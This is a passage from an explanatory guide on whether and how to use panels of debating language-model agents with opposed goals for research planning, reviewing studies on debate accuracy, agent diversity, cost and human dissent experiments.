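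### Why exchange alone adds nothing on average

Choi and colleagues explain their results with a simple mathematical model. An agent's belief is a count for each possible answer, and the agent gives each answer with probability proportional to its count. In every round, the agent receives the whole group's answers, including its own, and adds one to an answer's count for each time it was given.

Suppose there are two possible answers, and each of five agents starts with a count of 6 for the right one and 4 for the wrong one. Each agent then gives the right answer with probability 0.6. Of the five answers an agent hears, three are right on average. This brings its counts to 9 and 6, and 9/15 is still 0.6. If all five answers happen to be right, its belief in the right answer rises to 11/15, or 0.73, and if all five are wrong it falls to 6/15, or 0.4. These movements cancel on average, so if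 $p_t$ is the belief in the right answer after round t,

$$\mathbb{E}[p_{t+1} \mid \text{the beliefs after round } t] = p_t.$$

Mathematicians call such a quantity a martingale. A gambler's fortune in a series of fair games is another example.

If five agents answer independently and each is right with probability 0.6, a majority vote raises the probability of a right answer to 0.68. The agents can lose this advantage if they hear each other's answers before voting, because they then tend to make the same mistakes. In an experiment by Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, five debating agents agreed unanimously on a wrong answer for 16.4 per cent of questions, compared with 2.4 per cent for five independent agents.

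The theorem assumes that each agent's belief in the right answer equals the average belief of the agents it listens to. Opposed goals could break this assumption by giving the agents different views. But that alone doesn't help the group. Choi and colleagues extend the argument to mixed groups and find that a measure of the whole group's belief also stays the same on average.

A more promising assumption to break is the one about how agents listen. In the model they count answers and ignore reasons, so a wrong answer with a bad argument moves them as much as a right answer with a good one. Let a be the chance that a round of exchange corrects an agent who is wrong, and b the chance that it misleads an agent who is right. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi shows that if a share p of agents is right, the expected change in that share is

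$$(1-p)a - pb,$$

which is positive only if p is below a/(a+b). With a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, the threshold is 0.75. Agents who are right 60 per cent of the time gain 6 points in the next round, and agents who are right 85 per cent of the time lose 4. Good agents therefore need an exchange that favours the truth much more strongly than weak agents do.

To test the value of biasing a debate toward correct answers, Choi and colleagues froze each agent's answer as soon as it was right. After five rounds, accuracy on formal logic questions was 68 per cent, compared with 50 per cent without freezing. This method requires already knowing the answers. More practical rules, such as keeping an answer that the majority shares, also improved the debate, but with Qwen2.5-7B their average accuracy was still lower than that of a vote taken before the debate.

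An opposed goal might supply some of this bias. An agent that has to find the weakest inference in a plan must point to a particular step, and a bad plan should have more weak steps than a good one. But an agent that has to win for its side will attack good and bad plans equally hard. Its position is assigned, so the other agents can learn nothing from it and have to judge the arguments. The poor results of the two-sided design suggest that the judges in those tests could not do this well enough.

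Opposed goals can also lead agents to bring in different evidence, for example by searching different literature. If all the agents read only the same material, their messages cannot contain information about the answer that the material lacks, although discussion may help a model use it better. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested debate among five agents who each saw different parts of the evidence, where the evidence they had in common favoured the wrong candidate. After debate they chose correctly in 18.2 per cent of cases, compared with 1.0 per cent for a vote among agents who each saw only part of the evidence, using nearly the same number of tokens. However, choosing at random among the four candidates would have given 25 per cent, and debate with irrelevant messages taken from other cases gave 24.8 per cent. A single agent with all the evidence was right 92.5 per cent of the time and used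 about a thirtieth of the tokens. If the agents' findings fit into one prompt, it is probably better to give them all to a single agent than to have the agents exchange them in debate.

A single agent can use all the evidence only if it can find the relevant parts. Tran and Kiela corrupted the context supplied with the questions. When they replaced 30 per cent of the tokens with random ones, the single agent still did better than a chain of agents that each handled one step, but when they replaced 70 per cent, the chain did better. Adding irrelevant sentences did not put the chain ahead. The agents in the chain did not have opposed goals, so this result supports dividing up the reading of messy material more than it supports having agents argue about it.

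Using different models can also make the agents' mistakes less alike. Zhang, Cui and colleagues drew each answer at random from GPT-4o-mini or Llama 3.1-70B, and this improved every debate method they tried it on. Their best mixed debate averaged 76.7 per cent across the nine benchmarks, which beat the average of the two models reasoning alone. But their figures for GPT-4o-mini alone average 77.0, so someone who knew which model was stronger would have done as well without the debate. Ferreira and colleagues found that mixed teams of three models scored about one point lower after debating than a simple vote over nine answers from the same models.

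### Questions without a known answer

Nearly all these tests use questions with known answers, mostly numerical or multiple-choice. This makes the answers easy to mark, but it also makes voting possible and fixes the options in advance. A panel planning research can arrive at a plan that none of its members proposed, like the compromise in the neural network example. A majority vote cannot produce such a plan, and the model by Choi and colleagues does not allow for one.

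The few tests on more open-ended tasks are not encouraging either. When Choi and colleagues had agents write news summaries, three rounds of debate barely changed the overlap with the reference summaries. Ferreira and colleagues had small models write biographies of computer scientists and checked the claims against reference articles. Of the claims the judges could confirm or refute, 55.6 per cent were correct after debate, compared with 54.6 per cent for a single agent and 64.6 per cent for the nine-sample method. These tests measure accuracy, but an accurate research plan may still not be worth carrying out.

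In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had agents debate 50 political and social questions that have no correct answer. At least 70 per cent of replies reported strong agreement when the agents were told to seek common ground, compared with fewer than 20 per cent when they were told to stress-test each other's positions. Yet in more than 90 per cent of cases, an agent's last choice was the same as its first. Telling agents to oppose one another changed what they wrote much more than what they chose. Qian did not measure the quality of the answers. The result is a bigger problem for a research panel that waits for its members to change their minds than for one where a separate synthesiser reads the arguments.

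Research plans can't be combined by majority vote, so a fair test compares a panel with several planners that write plans independently, plus one further call that reads them all and writes the final plan. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi recommends this kind of comparison for free-form text, with both methods using the same number of tokens. None of these studies makes the comparison for research planning, so they don't show that a panel would fail there, but they do give designers a strong reason to try independent plans first.

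### When one model already argues with itself

Many of the models in these tests are small and reason only briefly before answering. Developers have since trained models to write long chains of reasoning first, which can look a lot like a debate. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026) compared the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 on 8,262 problems with that of DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model built from the same base, using another language model to label the texts. After allowing for length, R1's reasoning was 35 percentage points more likely to contain questions followed by answers, 21 points more likely to contain a switch of perspective, and 19 points more likely to reconcile conflicting views. These features were more common on harder problems.

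To test whether this behaviour helps, the researchers looked inside a smaller model trained from R1 and found a pattern of activity that tends to appear with conversational expressions of surprise such as "Oh!". Strengthening this pattern raised accuracy on a number puzzle from 27.1 to 54.8 per cent, and steering the model in the opposite direction lowered accuracy to 23.8 per cent. Strengthening it also led to more conflict between perspectives and more checking and backtracking, so it is hard to tell how much the internal argument contributed by itself. In a separate experiment, models rewarded only for correct answers and the right format developed conversational habits without being told to.

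A single reasoning model may already do some of what a panel would do, by arguing several views in its own reasoning. It is less clear how much this helps when planning research, because the evidence for a benefit comes mainly from problems with checkable answers. The views also share one text, so the model writes the later ones with the first framing already in its context. A panel can at least keep its agents apart until each has written something.

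An error analysis by Tran and Kiela shows that a wider search can fix mistakes caused by settling too early, but can also lose more correct answers than it gains. They compared a chain of agents with a single Gemini 2.5 Flash agent. On 72 questions, only the chain was right. The right answer appeared in the chain's reasoning in 42 per cent of these cases but in the single agent's in only 13 per cent, so the single agent had often not explored far enough. On another 124 questions, only the single agent was right, often because the chain had drifted away from the question.

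In March 2026, Abdelmoneum and colleagues described single planners that settled too quickly. Newer models have come out since, so a designer can check whether the intended planner has this fault by running it five times on the same problem, in separate sessions. If all five plans frame the problem the same way, or mention alternatives only to dismiss them in a sentence, a panel of opposed agents has a fault to correct. If the plans already differ usefully, the difficulty is in choosing and combining them.

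### What a panel costs

According to the published figures for pAI/MSc, a base run that ends in a formatted paper typically costs 10 to 40 dollars and takes 30 to 90 minutes. This price should include the persona council, but Abdelmoneum and colleagues do not list its cost separately. With counsel, the optional mode in which several models debate their drafts, a run costs 50 to 200 dollars and takes two to five hours. A run that combines counsel with a search over proof strategies costs 200 to 600 dollars.

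Counsel costs five times as much as the base run at both ends of the range. The same money would cover five base runs, and one could keep the best paper, but without an automatic score somebody would have to read all five. Counsel's price also includes debate at several later stages, so using opposed goals only for planning costs much less.

A better way to judge the cost is to compare it with what a bad plan would waste. If a panel adds c dollars to a project that costs R dollars, and a bad plan wastes the whole project, the panel pays for itself once it lowers the chance of a bad plan by c/R. For example, a 3-dollar panel has to save one project in ten if each costs 30 dollars, but only one in a thousand if each costs 3,000 dollars. This calculation compares the panel with doing nothing, though. If asking one planner for three separate plans costs 1 dollar and prevents most of the same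 failures, the panel is worth the extra 2 dollars only if it prevents enough of the remaining failures.

Token use is often the smaller drawback of opposed agents. Someone may have to read the disagreements and settle some of them, and a system meant to need at most ten human interventions in a whole project cannot use many of them in its first stage. The panel can also make the plan worse, just as debate turned many correct answers into wrong ones in the tests.

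### When to use a panel

It makes sense to try the cheap options first. Run whatever checks can settle part of the question, then ask one planner for the strongest case for each direction, and then have a further call combine several independent plans. Opposed goals are worth adding to this if most of the following are true:

- No program can score the plans, and people do not have time to compare many of them.
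- There is probably a good case for more than one direction, and the best plan depends on which case is right.
- Separate runs of a single planner keep returning to the same framing, even when the prompt asks for alternatives.
- The agents will search different sources or use different tools or models, so they have something new to tell one another.
- A bad plan would waste much more than the panel costs.

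A single planner is the better choice if any of these apply:

- A short experiment or an automatic check can decide the matter.
- The agents would all be copies of one model, reading the same material and arguing from memory.
- The planner already gets this kind of decision right most of the time, so that an exchange has more good choices to spoil than bad ones to correct.
- The disagreement is about what the project is for, and the people in charge have not decided.

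## Writing the goals and choosing how many agents

After deciding to use a panel, a designer has to choose what its agents will disagree about. Settling a disagreement is worth the effort only if it could change the plan, so the goals should conflict over whatever is most uncertain. Making one agent an optimist and another a pessimist doesn't ensure this, because they can argue about any part of a plan, including the parts that are obviously fine.

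### Starting from the trade-offs

It helps to list the problem's trade-offs before thinking about agents. In the neural network project, for example, a theorem about a tiny network is easier to prove but may teach engineers little. For each trade-off, the designer can sketch the best plan for each side as if the other didn't matter. If the two sketches are the same, the trade-off needs no agents. If the people in charge have already chosen a side, their choice should go in every agent's instructions as a fact. Each side of the remaining trade-offs should have an agent arguing for it.

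*QUARE* (Cheng, Kim and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach to software requirements, the statements of what a program must do. Its system has five agents, one each for safety, efficiency, energy use, security and privacy, and social and legal responsibility. All five use the same small model, GPT-4o-mini. Each agent's prompt defines its role and priorities, gives instructions for the task, and sets a format that includes a description and a rationale for every requirement.

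In one test, the agents wrote requirements for a self-driving car that combines readings from several sensors. The Safety agent allowed 500 milliseconds for this, so that the car could check the readings thoroughly. The Efficiency agent demanded 30 milliseconds, because the car makes a new driving plan ten times a second. The Safety agent then offered a fast check in 95 per cent of cases and a slow one when something looked wrong. The Efficiency agent replied with three conditions: the slow check must not hold up planning, the fast check must cover at least 99 per cent of cases, and the car must be able to keep planning in the meantime. The Safety agent accepted, and the agents replaced the disputed time limit with three sub-requirements that neither had started with.

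A research panel should break problems down like this, and the Efficiency agent's conditions made it possible. If that agent had only repeated that 500 milliseconds was too slow, the Safety agent would have had no conditions to build on.

The measurements provide less evidence about whether arguing helps. Averaged over five test systems, QUARE wrote 35 requirements and a single agent wrote 14. QUARE's requirements also covered a larger volume in a space with one dimension per quality. But the single agent had only one pass, and adding requirements can never shrink this volume. On average, QUARE's requirements were slightly closer to their centre than the single agent's were. The five agents' coverage was also about the same before they negotiated as afterwards, so most of the extra coverage came from giving them different concerns at the start.

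Before the agents negotiate, QUARE sorts each suspected clash by whether the two requirements may be redundant, compete for a limited resource, or be logically incompatible. *ArgRE* (2026), a related system, uses the same three kinds. The sorting is also useful for checking a draft list of research trade-offs. If two goals turn out to be redundant, one agent can take both. If they compete for money or time, both agents need to know the budget, because without a limit each can ask for more. Two goals are logically incompatible if, for example, one agent wants to keep the test questions secret until the end and another wants to tune the method on them. A larger budget would not resolve that conflict.

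QUARE checks for conflicts only between requirements with similar wording. That would miss many conflicts in a research plan, where a proof and a large experiment can need the same month even if their descriptions share no words. Adding up the time and other resources each agent's proposal would need is a better way to find those conflicts.

### A manner is not a goal

A goal should require something that another agent or a person can check. "Be sceptical" is only an instruction about how to write, so an agent can follow it by adding a few doubts to any plan, good or bad, and nobody can say that it has failed.

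A good example is the literature agent in pAI/MSc, which assumes the central claim is already known and looks for evidence of this by searching literature databases and following citations from paper to paper. Abdelmoneum and colleagues describe its job as "try to kill the novelty claim". It must give each claim one of four verdicts: open, partial, known, or known in an equivalent form. After either of the last two, the system has to reformulate the contribution or give explicit evidence that the existing result does not cover the new one.

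Anyone can check a verdict of "known" by opening the cited paper. The agent can also report that it found no reason to reject the claim. Without that option, it would have to invent an objection. Because the verdict has a consequence, a strong objection cannot get lost in a paragraph of general concerns.

A verdict of "open" is harder to check, because a cursory search also produces it. A designer who copies this agent should therefore ask for a list of its searches. An agent that assumes the claim is known may also make the opposite mistake and see an equivalent result in any paper that looks similar. Requiring it to state which existing theorem implies which part of the claim would make this mistake harder. Abdelmoneum and colleagues do not report how often the verdicts are right.

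Another agent in pAI/MSc reviews the finished draft. Its instructions replace a vague standard with yes-or-no questions about five defects, including missing research questions, unfinished sections and formal claims with no sketch of a proof. Any one of these defects limits the paper's score to 4, however well written it is, and a score of 8 or more means the paper is nearly ready to publish. Instructions for reviewing plans could do the same, for example by replacing "is this feasible?" with "does any step need more computing time than the project has?"

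### What would make an agent concede

An agent with an opposing goal can refuse ever to give way, so that no disagreement is resolved, or give way at the first objection and add nothing. Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?*, discuss both risks for a chatbot that argues against its user's moral views. Before the conversation starts, a separate agent writes down the opposing position: its core values, the commitments it will not give up, the specific claims it would make, and its main reason for rejecting the user's view. They worry that without this, the chatbot would mirror the user's wording and merely invert whatever the user had said.

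They have not yet evaluated the tool, and research planning is less heated than the topics they have in mind. Still, there seems to be a real risk that agents on a panel will merely invert each other's plans. An agent that reads a rival's plan before forming its own position can easily oppose the plan by negating each step. Having the agent write its position first takes very little work.

For research, the brief should also separate what the agent must defend from what it may compromise on. The theoretical agent in the neural network project might have to insist on a proof but be free to choose the size of the network. The brief should also name the evidence that would require the agent to concede, as in "Drop the theorem if a published counterexample covers the two-layer case." If it says "Concede if the other agent makes a convincing case" instead, the decision will depend on the model's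 general tendency to agree.

Putting this together, a brief for a planning agent should contain:

- A result to aim for, which competes with at least one other agent's goal for the same money, time or design choice.
- The form of the output, which for planning means a list of sub-problems with their order, dependencies and costs.
- A way to report that the agent looked and found nothing.
- The evidence that would make it give way. This should be something the panel can get while it is planning, such as a paper, a cost estimate or a short calculation. If only an experiment could provide it, the agent should propose that experiment as a sub-problem.
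- What to do after giving way, so that an agent whose own plan has lost starts looking for weaknesses in the plan that beat it.

### Different roles for different stages and fields

AutoResearchClaw uses different agents before and after the experiments. The Innovator, Pragmatist and Contrarian debate the hypotheses beforehand. Afterwards, an Optimist picks out the strongest findings, a Skeptic questions their statistical significance and looks for other explanations, and a Methodologist checks whether others could reproduce the results and whether test data leaked into training. Changing the roles makes sense because the main uncertainty shifts from what is worth trying to how much the results prove.

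Liu and colleagues also replace the roles when the topic is particle physics. A Theorist proposes new particles or symmetries, a Phenomenologist works out what they would look like in data, and an Experimentalist asks whether a real detector could tell that signal from the background. When the results arrive, a Model-Builder takes the Theorist's place. The machine learning roles are mostly attitudes to risk and could be used in any field. The physics roles are based on how a proposal can fail, since an elegant theory may predict nothing observable and an observable effect may be too faint for the detector. Choosing roles this way is closer to starting from the trade-offs. Liu and colleagues found that removing debate made the papers worse, but did not compare one set of roles with another.

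They do describe the same roles helping in one run but not in another. The topic was cross-validation, a family of methods for estimating how well a model will do on new data. In a run with human guidance at important points, the Pragmatist warned that one method might take too long, and the Contrarian asked whether the planned comparison could detect any differences. The synthesiser then narrowed the hypotheses. In the fully automatic run, the panel accepted the hypotheses without checking whether the comparison could detect differences. All eight methods gave identical results, so the paper had no basis for choosing the best one.

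A Contrarian told to look for weaknesses might not think of that one. A more specific brief could require it to name a result that would favour either side in each comparison, and to ask for a small pilot if it cannot. Liu and colleagues already require each final hypothesis to include a condition that would show it has failed.

Roles can also specify expertise. In *Beyond Brainstorming*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2025) had groups of three agents write research proposals on 20 machine learning topics, with 1,000 proposals for each kind of group. DeepSeek-V3 played every role, and another model scored the proposals out of ten. Groups that mixed disciplines averaged 8.52 and groups that mixed senior and junior researchers averaged 8.48, compared with 7.75 for a single agent that reflected on its own work. Groups of only early-career researchers averaged 7.73. They held the same sort of discussion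 as the diverse groups, so extra computation cannot fully explain why the diverse groups did better.

The early-career and senior agents were the same model and had the same knowledge, so the prompt changed only what they wrote. Designers should therefore be careful with details that make a role more lifelike, because telling a model "you are a first-year student" may mainly make its ideas less ambitious.

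The effect of such roles on feasibility is less clear. Mixed seniority slightly raised workability scores in the tests by Chen and colleagues. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), groups with a "vertical" structure, Chen and colleagues' term for mixed seniority, scored 7.92 for novelty and 6.43 for workability, while groups with a "naive" structure scored 6.75 and 7.03. Language models did the scoring in both cases. None of these agents had opposed goals, so if anything the results suggest giving one agent on a panel of imaginative experts the job of keeping the plan feasible.

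### How many agents

Adding an agent helps only as far as it contributes something that the others have not. There is a standard formula for this in survey statistics, where people from the same household tend to give similar answers. If $\rho$ measures how closely the answers agree, from 0 for independent to 1 for identical, then N agents are worth

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With ρ = 0.5, three agents are worth 1.5 and five are worth 1.67, and even a thousand are worth less than 2. If the designer can reduce ρ to 0.2 by writing more distinct goals, three agents are worth 2.14. Making three agents more different is then better than adding any number of similar ones.

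Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, applied this formula to teams of up to thirty small models. On hard multiple-choice questions, thirty debating copies of one model gave answers no more varied than a single copy's. On mathematics problems, thirty debating copies were equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones, while thirty that only rechecked their own answers were equivalent to about 6. Of the changes they tried, only mixing different models raised the limit. They also predicted the results for large teams from teams of two, three and five, with an average error of at most 12 per cent.

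These agents shared one goal and answered questions with a right answer, so the tests do not show how far opposed goals would reduce ρ. The small pilot is still a good idea for panels. A designer can run three to five agents, count the sub-problems that appear in only one agent's plan, and stop adding agents when a new one mostly repeats the others. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) attributes the gains from larger teams to the number of non-redundant lines of reasoning rather than the number of agents. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* reports a similar pattern for open-ended ideas, where each new agent added some diversity but less than a completely different perspective would have.

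Liu and colleagues ran their hypothesis panel ten times each with two, three and five agents. Two agents ended up arguing for and against, and their hypotheses were 23 per cent less diverse than those of three. Five agents used 67 per cent more tokens than three, but their hypotheses were only 8 per cent more diverse because the additional agents largely repeated the others.

Two agents seem to give more diversity per token than three, although Liu and colleagues conclude that three give the most. Judging by the 67 per cent figure, token use seems to grow in proportion to the number of agents, so two should use a third fewer tokens than three, and they lose only 23 per cent of the diversity. The case for three is that the third agent adds much more diversity than the fourth or fifth. If three agents score 100 for diversity, two score 77 and five score 108, so the third adds 23 points and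 the next two add about 4 each. The exact percentages should be treated with caution, because they come from only ten runs and Liu and colleagues do not say how they measured diversity.

Chen and colleagues found that the quality of whole proposals levelled off in the same way. With eight rounds of discussion, groups of three, four and five scored 8.09, 8.10 and 8.09. The researchers also checked their model judges against two graduate students, whose scores for 40 proposals differed from the models' by less than half a point on average. In a separate blind test, human readers preferred the group's proposal to the single agent's in 35 of 40 pairs.

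*Exploring Design of Multi-Agent LLM Dialogues for Research Ideation* (Ueda, Hirota and colleagues, 2025) tested where in the process an additional agent is most useful. GPT-4o-mini generated 7,000 ideas on seven topics in AI. In the baseline, the model proposed ideas, criticised them once and revised them. Other versions had several critics, or gave either the critic or the proposer a specialism such as physics or psychology. Ueda and colleagues measured variety as the share of ideas left after removing near-duplicates. To measure quality, they had GPT-4 compare each version's ideas with the baseline's in a tournament. A version only as good as the baseline should supply about half of the top ideas.

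| Version | Share of ideas that are distinct | Share of the top 10 | Share of the top 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No critique | 0.69 | – | – |
| Baseline, one self-critique | 0.77 | – | – |
| Two critics | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| Three critics | 0.80 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| Four critics | 0.79 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Specialist critic | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Specialist proposer | 0.81 | 0.45 | 0.49 |

The variety of ideas stopped increasing at three critics, and adding critics never made GPT-4 prefer the ideas to the baseline's. This is consistent with the formula, since the critics were all the same model with the same instructions. Of these two measures, a specialist critic improved only GPT-4's preference, and a specialist proposer improved only variety. Repeating the critique and revision three times raised variety to 0.85, more than adding critics did, and a fourth repetition added almost nothing.

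The preference results are weak evidence, however. The top-ten lists for the seven topics have 70 places in total, and 0.55 of them is only three or four more than half. A fair coin tossed 70 times would miss an even split by at least that much about four times in ten. No human rated any of the ideas, and Ueda and colleagues warn that relying on one automatic judge introduces bias. GPT-4 may favor ideas from the related model GPT-4o-mini, but that should affect both sides of each comparison. A bias toward a certain style is more worrying, because a specialist critic could change a proposal's style without improving the research. Ueda and colleagues also write that varied critics make proposals more feasible, although GPT-4 only chose which idea was better.

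Three agents is a reasonable number to start with. A fourth should be added only if it would argue for a side of a trade-off that none of the others defends.

### A worked example

Suppose a team wants to know whether training a model on its own filtered outputs reduces its factual errors. The team has enough resources for twelve training runs and 100 hours of human fact-checking. This example, including its plans and numbers, is invented to show how to write briefs, so it isn't evidence that a panel finds more than a single planner does.

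A single planner might divide the problem like this:

1. Collect factual questions with known answers, and count the model's errors on them.
2. Have the model answer a separate set of questions ten times each, and keep the answers on which most attempts agree.
3. Train the model on the answers that pass this filter.
4. Count the errors on the original questions again.
5. Repeat with a stricter and a looser filter.

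This is a sensible plan, but it hides two trade-offs. Short questions with known answers are easy to mark, while users mostly read longer answers that are hard to mark. And every run spent looking for a bigger improvement is unavailable for finding out whether the improvement is real. Three agents can cover these trade-offs if one of them, the Practitioner, argues for both realistic answers and a bigger improvement. Its brief could read:

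> Your goal is a training recipe that a company could adopt to reduce the factual errors its users see. Plan for paragraph-length answers to real user questions. Submit at most five sub-problems, in order, with the training runs and checking hours each needs. Also state the smallest drop in errors that would make the recipe worth adopting. Switch to short answers if two people checking the same fifty paragraphs disagree about more than one claim in ten.

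An Explainer argues for clean comparisons:

> Your goal is to find out which part of the procedure causes any change in the number of errors. Plan to use short questions with known answers, and change one thing at a time. Hand in at most five sub-problems in order, with their costs. For each comparison, name the two explanations it separates and the result each predicts. Drop a comparison if another agent shows that neither result would change what a company should do.

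A Sceptic has to look for false improvements:

> Your goal is to find ways the number of errors could fall without the model becoming more reliable. Submit up to three, each with a test, the resources the test needs, and the result that would show you were wrong. If you find none, say so and list what you considered. Withdraw an objection once the plan includes a measurement that would expose the problem.

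All three briefs would also state the budget and tell an agent that has given way to look for the weakest step in the leading plan. The agents might then hand in these divisions:

| Agent | Sub-problems | Training runs | Checking hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practitioner | Collect real questions and check paragraph-length answers; compare three filters on two sizes of model, twice each; check that other abilities have not suffered | 12 | 80 |
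| Explainer | Measure how many wrong answers pass the filter; train on filtered answers, on equally many unfiltered ones, and on equally many that match the answer key, four times each; test on topics absent from training | 12 | 0 |
| Sceptic | Count right answers and refusals as well as errors; have people mark answers without knowing which model wrote them; repeat one training run four times to see how much the result varies by chance | 4 | 60 |

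Together, the agents request 28 training runs and 140 hours, so not all of their requests can be met. Some requests overlap, since the Explainer's repeated runs would also show how much the result varies by chance. Two of the sub-problems missing from the single planner's list would change the plan without requiring a training run.

One is the Explainer's question about the filter. Suppose the model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, and that 60 answers pass the filter, of which 54 are right. The filter raises accuracy from 70 to 90 per cent among the answers it keeps. But 24 of the model's 30 errors are on questions that the filter removed, so the training data leave out most of what the model gets wrong. They also include six errors that the model makes consistently, which training may reinforce. Any improvement would have to carry over from questions the model could already answer.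 The team should therefore measure the accuracy of the kept and removed answers before any training, and can skip all twelve runs if the kept answers are no more accurate than the rest.

The other is the Sceptic's question about refusals. Suppose that after training the model answers 56 questions correctly and 24 incorrectly, and declines to answer the other 20. The single planner would report that errors had fallen by a fifth, from 30 to 24. But 30 per cent of the answers the model gives would still be wrong, as before, and it would answer 14 fewer questions correctly. The team has to decide before training whether that would count as success.

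## Choosing between assigned dissent and real differences of view

All three briefs in that example could go to copies of one model. The Practitioner, the Explainer and the Sceptic would then disagree because their instructions require it, even if that model would recommend the same plan every time without a brief. The alternative is to find agents that already favour different plans and let them defend their own choices. Only a few tests compare these options for language models, but researchers have studied assigned and real dissent in groups of people for decades.

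### Assigned dissent compared with none

Mason (1969), in *A Dialectical Approach to Strategic Planning*, proposed a method for exposing the assumptions behind a company's plan and suggesting better ones. The method, now called dialectical inquiry, uses the same data to build two plans on opposite assumptions, and then has supporters of each plan debate. Mason tried it at one company, RMK Abrasives, and reported that it revealed assumptions. But Chanin, Wulwick and Shapiro (1984), in *A Study of Comparative Effectiveness of Problem-Solving Technologies*, point out that the field studies by Mason, Mitroff and their associates had no control groups, reported no statistics and relied on the opinions of participants or researchers. The evidence for the persona council in pAI/MSc has the same weaknesses.

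Later researchers ran controlled experiments that usually included a second method, devil's advocacy. A devil's advocate attacks the group's plan but doesn't have to offer another. In 1986, Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan compared both methods with ordinary discussion aimed at consensus, and had judges rate the groups' assumptions and plans. In *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches* (1989), Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner made the same comparison with middle managers. Groups using either method made significantly better decisions than consensus groups, with no difference between the two methods. Their members also reconsidered their own assumptions more, but were less willing to accept the group's decision.

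Schweiger and Sandberg (1989) found in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making* that groups with assigned conflict produced better recommendations than their members' individual average, while consensus groups did not. A designer can check a panel of agents the same way, by comparing its final plan with the plans the agents wrote before they talked.

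Chanin and colleagues had 94 business students, in 24 teams, run competing firms in a simulation lasting three simulated years. Six teams used opposed plans, six used devil's advocacy and twelve used methods that avoid conflict. All six teams with opposed plans finished in the top half of their industry, compared with three of the six that used devil's advocacy. Return on investment averaged 16.1 per cent with opposed plans and 13.8 per cent with devil's advocacy. The number of teams was small, and if the two methods were equally good, all three teams in the bottom half would still be devil's-advocacy teams one time in eleven by chance.

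The teams with opposed plans also started differently, because each member wrote a plan before the debate, while a devil's advocate had one finished plan to criticise. Separate drafting could therefore explain their advantage just as well as conflict could. But separate drafting cannot have been enough by itself, because members of the six "Delphi" teams also wrote separate plans, and only one of those teams reached the top half. Instead of debating, Delphi members received a summary of one another's plans, with averages for the numerical decisions. Their weak results may be due more to the averaging than to the separate drafting.

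Other studies disagree about which kind of assigned conflict is better. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, gave 25 groups a complex planning task. The groups with devil's advocates produced better assumptions than those with opposed plans, but took longer. Chanin and Simko (1991), in *The Boundaries Extended*, repeated the 1986 design in a business simulation with 16 groups of students and 8 of managers. Opposed plans led to more spending on factories and research. Chanin and Simko count this as better long-term positioning, but a firm can invest too much. Their participants were more satisfied with conflict than with consensus, the opposite of what Schweiger and colleagues found.

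Fjermestad's *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making* (2019) reviewed the 52 studies published since Mason's. Case and field studies support opposed plans, while experiments favour devil's advocacy. The field studies often lacked controls, so this difference does not show that opposed plans work better in real organisations.

It is easier to show that assigned dissent beats no dissent. In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (2006), Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues cite Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis as evidence that both methods improve group decisions, but add that the improvement could come from the structure these methods give a discussion rather than from dissent. Assigned dissent also doesn't always help. In *Virtual Group Strategic Decision Making Using Structured Conflict and Consensus Approaches* (2005), groups that communicated by computer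 felt they had evaluated the options more deeply with opposed plans than with consensus, but their decisions were no better. A designer could similarly mistake a panel's thorough-looking debate for a better decision.

### Role-played dissent compared with real dissent

None of those experiments compared assigned dissent with real disagreement. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth ran two that did, and describes them in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). In the first, four people separated by partitions used computers to discuss how much compensation an injured person should get. They could choose among eight ranges, from "$1 to $75,000" to "over $525,000", and everyone started below $150,000. Each participant then read that two of the others agreed with them. In some groups the third also agreed. In others the third argued for a high award, either sincerely or because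 the experimenter had asked them to play devil's advocate. The sincere dissenter and the devil's advocate made the same arguments.

Afterwards, the participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter listed more thoughts of their own, rather than paraphrases, and considered both sides. Those who had faced a devil's advocate mostly came up with more arguments for the position they already held. The experiment measured only thoughts, so it doesn't show who reached the fairest award.

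The second experiment in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) measured the number and quality of solutions to a management problem. Groups of four discussed the problem for eight rounds, while an accomplice of the experimenters typed in scripted dissent. In one condition the dissenter seemed sincere. In the other three the dissenter was a devil's advocate whose real opinion was unknown, known to oppose the assigned argument, or known to match it. Participants came up with more and better solutions after sincere dissent than after any of the role-played versions, including the one in which the devil's advocate was known to believe the argument. Results did not differ among the three role-played versions.

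The sincere dissent in these experiments was also scripted. Participants read the same words in every condition, and only their beliefs about the dissenter differed. The results therefore show how people respond to apparent sincerity. They don't show that people who really disagree make better arguments, which is a main reason to want them in a group.

*Productive conflict in group decision making* (Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey, 2002) compared real disagreement with the use of a devil's advocate. The researchers put 201 employees and managers into groups of three. In some groups, all the members had individually preferred the same option, and in others, one member differed from the majority. Half of the conditions also included a devil's advocate. The researchers measured whether groups chose to read mainly information that supported their favoured option. Real disagreement reduced this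 bias more than a devil's advocate did. Frey and Schulz-Hardt (2001) report the same ordering, but also found that devil's advocacy did reduce the bias. Neither result is about whether the groups decided correctly.

Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues tested that with a "hidden profile", a problem in which the group has the information to find the best option but no member has enough of it alone. Suppose candidate A has six strengths and candidate B has four. All three members of a group know B's four, but each knows a different two of A's. Each member therefore sees four strengths for B and two for A, and prefers B. If they pool what they know, they can see that A has more strengths. In the original experiment of this kind, by Stasser and Titus in 1985, 83 per cent of groups chose correctly when every member had all the information, compared with 18 per cent when it was divided among them.

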